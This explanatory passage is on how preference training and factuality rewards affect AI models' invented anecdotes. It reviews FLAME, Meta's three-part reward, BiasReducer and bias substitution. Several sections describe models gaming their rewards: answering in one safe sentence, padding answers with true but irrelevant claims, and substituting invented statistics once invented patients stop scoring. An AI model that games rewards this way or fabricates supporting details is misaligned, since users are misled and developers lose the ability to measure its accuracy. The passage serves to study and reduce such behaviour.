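In 2022, OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests. In the tests, though, they could still choose a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and wasn't on a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. This exception would allow a rater who found Dennis's story very helpful to choose it, but it wouldn't cover Claire's story, which is part of medical advice.

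OpenAI used the stricter priorities only for testing, so the project can't show what a model would have learned from them. Models trained with the looser priorities were no less truthful than GPT-3, their base model. When working from a supplied text, they made up facts less often than GPT-3 did, although the sample answers may account for much of the improvement.

A newer guide such as Nvidia's could tell raters to count a named private person as an error unless the answer gives a source or admits that the person is imaginary. This would add almost no work, because raters could apply the rule by reading the answer, without searching for Claire. The rule would also count against Amina, who is real, if the answer gave no source for her, but the user can't tell her from an invented person either.

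Stricter instructions help only when raters notice that a case is invented. Suppose again that an answer with an invented case wins 65% of comparisons when the rater doesn't notice, and that stricter instructions lower its win rate from 40% to 10% when the rater does. If raters notice 9% of the time, the overall win rate falls only from 63% to 60%. If they notice half the time, it falls from 52.5% to 37.5%.

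### More help for raters

Expertise, time and search tools all help raters notice errors, but they cost money. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite a project in which professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one AI-written biography of a well-known person. Checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or $4 each. OpenAI's contractors ranked at least four answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. At the same rates, checking all those answers would cost over $500,000 and take one person about ten years of full-time work. A large lab could afford that. But the biographies were unusually easy to check because their subjects were famous, and raters couldn't look up Claire's medical history however much the lab spent.

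An AI critic could do some of the checking and show raters its objections. But raters may trust the critic when it is mistaken, as people did when ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict on a claim and explained it. A critique is safer if the rater can confirm it quickly, such as "The answer gives no source for Claire" rather than "This answer is inaccurate."

Developers can also ask for separate scores for accuracy and style, so that a charming story can't make up for an error. This doesn't help when raters miss the error, as Wu and Aji's crowdworkers often did even when they scored accuracy separately. Separate scores are more useful when the accuracy score is based on something other than the rater's impression.

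### Rewards that check each claim

Tian and colleagues replaced the rater with a program that checks facts. For each prompt, their model wrote several short biographies of a well-known person or several answers to a medical question. GPT-3.5 split each response into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. In every pair of responses to the same prompt, the one with the larger share of supported claims counted as better. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

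Another version of the method needs no reference text. It turns each claim into a question, has a language model answer it 20 times, and uses the share of answers that agree as a measure of confidence. The table shows the average number of claims per answer from Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct | Biographies: incorrect | Medical: correct | Medical: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample answers only | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
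| Meta's RLHF version | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| Wikipedia checks | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Human evaluators confirmed the improvement for an older model, Llama 1. They judged 58% of the claims in its biographies accurate before the training with Wikipedia checks and 85% afterward.

Tian and colleagues also noticed that, after the training, the answers had more direct sentences and less of a "conversational or story-telling style". GPT-4 judged the Wikipedia-trained version less conversational on 77.5% of 40 questions for Llama 1 and 65.6% of 32 questions for Llama 2. These samples are small, but they suggest that rewarding accuracy can reduce storytelling without penalising it directly. The change also had a drawback for readers, since one set of biographies no longer told events in a natural order.

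Asking the model about Claire several times could reveal, without a search, that it invented her. It would probably give her a different age or home town each time, so the claims about her would score badly. Amina's details would also score badly if the model had never learned them.

Accuracy is only part of what users want, so *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used separate rewards for accuracy and for following instructions. It applied the accuracy reward only to prompts that call for facts, so the model could still invent freely when asked for a story about a pig that goes to the moon. The baseline, ordinary preference training in which Llama 2 70B judged its own answers, raised true claims per biography from 21.1 to 24.6, but raised false claims more, from 26.8 to 35.0. FLAME produced 25.9 true claims and 28.5 false ones, and followed instructions about as well as the baseline.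 When asked about a little-known actor, the baseline wrote a detailed answer full of mistakes, while FLAME wrote a shorter one.

Rewarding accurate answers from experts or search engines can teach a model to invent facts, even if raters always choose the more accurate answer. In an earlier experiment in the same work, Lin and colleagues had Llama 2 7B write biographies with the help of retrieved documents, which raised the share of supported claims from 39% to 55%. They then trained the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote unaided. Without the documents, the trained model's share of supported claims was only 23.5%, compared with 41.6% for a model trained on its own answers, ranked by accuracy. The likely explanation is that the documents contained facts the model didn't know, so it learned to supply that kind of detail whether or not it had any.

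### Scoring well by saying less

If the reward is simply the share of claims that are true, one safe sentence earns full marks. A model can also fill its answer with true statements about something else. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe a model that was asked who Leon Wildes is. It replied that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage both tricks, the team at Meta designed a reward with three parts:

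$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1 + F) + \mu J$$

*T* is the number of claims in the answer, and *F* is the number of those claims that a web search supports. The first part rewards precision, and the second rewards detail. *J* is 1 if an AI rater prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. This discourages irrelevant answers. The weights λ and μ balance the parts.

An answer with ten claims, all supported, earns 0.91 for precision, while one with 40 supported claims out of 50 earns 0.78. If λ is 0.1, adding the reward for detail raises the scores to 1.15 and 1.16. The table shows how different balances affected Llama 3.1 8B on average across six tests.

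| Parts of the reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

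The reward for precision and detail led the model to pad its answers with true but less relevant statements. As a result, the answers got the best factual scores, but the AI judge rated them lowest.

Whether Claire's story raises this reward depends on whether the checker counts the claims about her. Suppose an answer about the migraine tablets makes ten supported claims and then adds four unsupported ones about Claire. If the checker counts those four, the precision score falls from 0.91 to 10/15, or 0.67. With μ at 0.1, as in the table, the AI rater's approval can add only 0.1, so including her story lowers the total reward. But the checker extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable. If it skips her private history, the precision score stays at 0.91 and a vivid story can still add the extra 0.1.

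Checking claims during training also takes a lot of computing power. The original checker needed about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running many checks at once on 32 high-end graphics processors. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual checklist with a length penalty and an ordinary preference reward model that keeps answers readable. If that reward model scores stories higher, training would again reward stories as well as readability.

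Independent tests of these methods have been disappointing. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five of them, including FLAME and Meta's three-part reward, but could not fully reproduce any. FLAME again improved accuracy, but its answers beat the ordinary method's in only 37.7% of comparisons, below the published 51.2%. When the team trained one 8-billion-parameter model with each method and tested the results in the same way, no method gave a substantial gain. A method called FAITH achieved the highest share of supported claims on biographies by answering very briefly. Its answers contained an average of 0.4 supported claims each, compared with 12 for the original model.

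This is weaker evidence against the three-part reward than it looks, because Amatya and colleagues gave it about a tenth of the published training. Their results also depended heavily on the checker. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of a web search lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points, a bigger change than any training method produced. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand. Where the two agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward built on such a checker would discourage many true claims that are hard to look up, including Amina's story.

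### Editing the reward model

If a developer keeps human preferences as the reward, another option is to correct the reward model after training it. Its final layer multiplies an internal description of the answer, a list of numbers *h*, by a list of weights *w*, and adds up the results to get the score. BiasReducer, the method from Liu and colleagues, changes only those weights. To correct for length, for example, it compares longer and shorter answers, including rewrites made for the purpose, and finds the direction *C* in which *h* tends to move as answers get longer. It then reduces the weights along that direction:

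$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C$$

With λ at 1, moving an answer along *C* no longer changes its score, and a smaller λ removes only part of the effect. BiasReducer sets λ separately for each feature, using the largest correction that keeps the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a limit. For a new set of answers, it identifies the features that influence the scores most and corrects up to a few of them. This step doesn't require data on which answers people preferred, and 100 examples were enough to reproduce the full-data selection in 89% of trials.

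The edit doesn't require retraining the reward model. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on a hard test that pits substance against style, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. On Arena votes for the shorter, plainer answer, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is about chance, so on those votes the edit removed a misleading preference but didn't give the reward models a good way to choose. In one training run, a small language model's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one. The main training results cover quality, verbosity and flattery but not factual accuracy.

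BiasReducer's features include length, formatting, confidence and flattery. A developer could add storytelling by writing pairs of answers with and without an anecdote. That should make stories less common, but it wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate, because the reward model still couldn't distinguish true stories from false ones.

### Where the pressure goes next

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias can shift the problem to another feature. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together and often accompany good answers. If a developer removes the reward for one of them, training still pushes the language model towards whatever else raises its score. The researchers classify the possible outcomes by whether the answers actually improve and whether another unwanted feature changes.

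| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

If a developer stops rewarding one kind of invented evidence, a model could substitute another. Suppose a model gives plain answers 80% of the time, adds an invented patient 10% of the time and adds an invented statistic 10% of the time. Each invention earns 0.2 extra points, and β is 0.1. By the formula for an optimally trained model, each kind of invention would end up in about 32% of answers. If the developer then removes the bonus for patients, they fall to 6%, but invented statistics rise to 45%. The share of answers with either kind of invention falls from 65% to 51%, so a developer who counted only invented patients would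 greatly overestimate the improvement.

The usual test of a correction, scoring a fixed set of answers, can't reveal this. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no such test can reliably distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and changes only the language model that the developer is about to train. The test results are identical in all four cases, but training produces four different outcomes. They differ because training leads the model to write new kinds of answers, in which features that hardly matter in the test set may matter a great deal.

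The researchers also produced a substitution in practice by training Llama 3.2 3B with the Skywork reward model and subtracting points for length. They used three strengths of penalty, with four runs of each. The average answer was 204 tokens with no penalty and 170 with the strongest one. Over the same range, the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, so the penalty caused the decline.

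It is less certain that a reward for confidence drove the change. A model that has to write less may drop its caveats and the reasoning that helped it find the answer. That would be just as bad for users, but a developer would only need to relax the length penalty, without also correcting the reward for confidence.

Published corrections rarely come with the evidence needed to settle such questions. A survey of 30 works on reducing bias in preference learning found that none reported enough to establish a clean success. Twelve showed that the trained model's answers improved but didn't report changes in a full set of other unwanted features. The survey recommends trying each correction on at least two different language models and measuring length, confidence and flattery in what those models then write. This takes more work than scoring a fixed set of answers, since it requires either a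 short training run or having each model write many answers and keeping the best-scoring ones.

If a correction targets stories, the list should also include invented statistics, quotations and references. The Skywork reward model already scores other kinds of made-up details higher, so training could easily produce more of these inventions once stories no longer raise the score.

### Vivid examples without invented people

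Developers can also write rules for the finished model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes a commitment to give people trustworthy information on matters of safety. It also sets defaults for honesty, factuality, personality and style, according to Guo and Wolfe (2026), who released a set of tests for whether models follow the document.

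OpenAI makes a separate commitment about system messages, the instructions that a chatbot's operator gives the model. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it promises never to use them to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Liang and colleagues found that system messages can lead a model to make more unverified claims. The promise doesn't cover a shop that builds a sales assistant on the same model and writes its own instructions.

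Under a general default of honesty, a model's developer could regard Claire as either a lie or an illustration. A more specific rule would be easier to test. It could require the model to present a person as real only when it has a source, make every other example plainly hypothetical, and never claim human experiences of its own. Such rules can work, since a single instruction stopped Chen's chatbot from making up a life story.

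Banning vivid examples altogether would be simpler, but stories can be slightly more engaging than plain facts and tend to fade from memory more slowly than statistics. This matters for advice such as backing up a laptop, which users won't follow if they forget it by the next morning.

Labelling an example as hypothetical should preserve most of this benefit, since Green and Brock's readers were no less absorbed in a story labelled as fiction. But many of those readers forgot the label, so a user who reads about "a hypothetical patient called Claire" could later remember her as real.

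Leaving out the imaginary person avoids this. "Suppose your laptop died tonight. Which files would you lose?" is as easy to picture as Dennis's story, much shorter, and can't later be mistaken for another person's experience. The tablet answer could use the same form, with figures to show how typical the example is: "If you have eight attacks a month now, you might have three or four on the tablets. About 35 people in 100 notice little change, and 5 stop because of dizziness."

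Developers could train models to use open hypotheticals instead of invented people, using preference pairs that differ only in this respect and always favor the hypothetical. Whoever writes the pairs knows which people are invented, so nobody has to search for them. The training might need few new examples, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used no more than 1,000 per feature. The set would also need pairs that favor a real, sourced case over a hypothetical one, or the model might learn to turn true cases into hypotheticals too.

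Raters tend to mark down answers that resemble refusals, so they would also need instructions to reward answers that contain the trial figures instead of a patient's story, along with an admission that the model has no real one.
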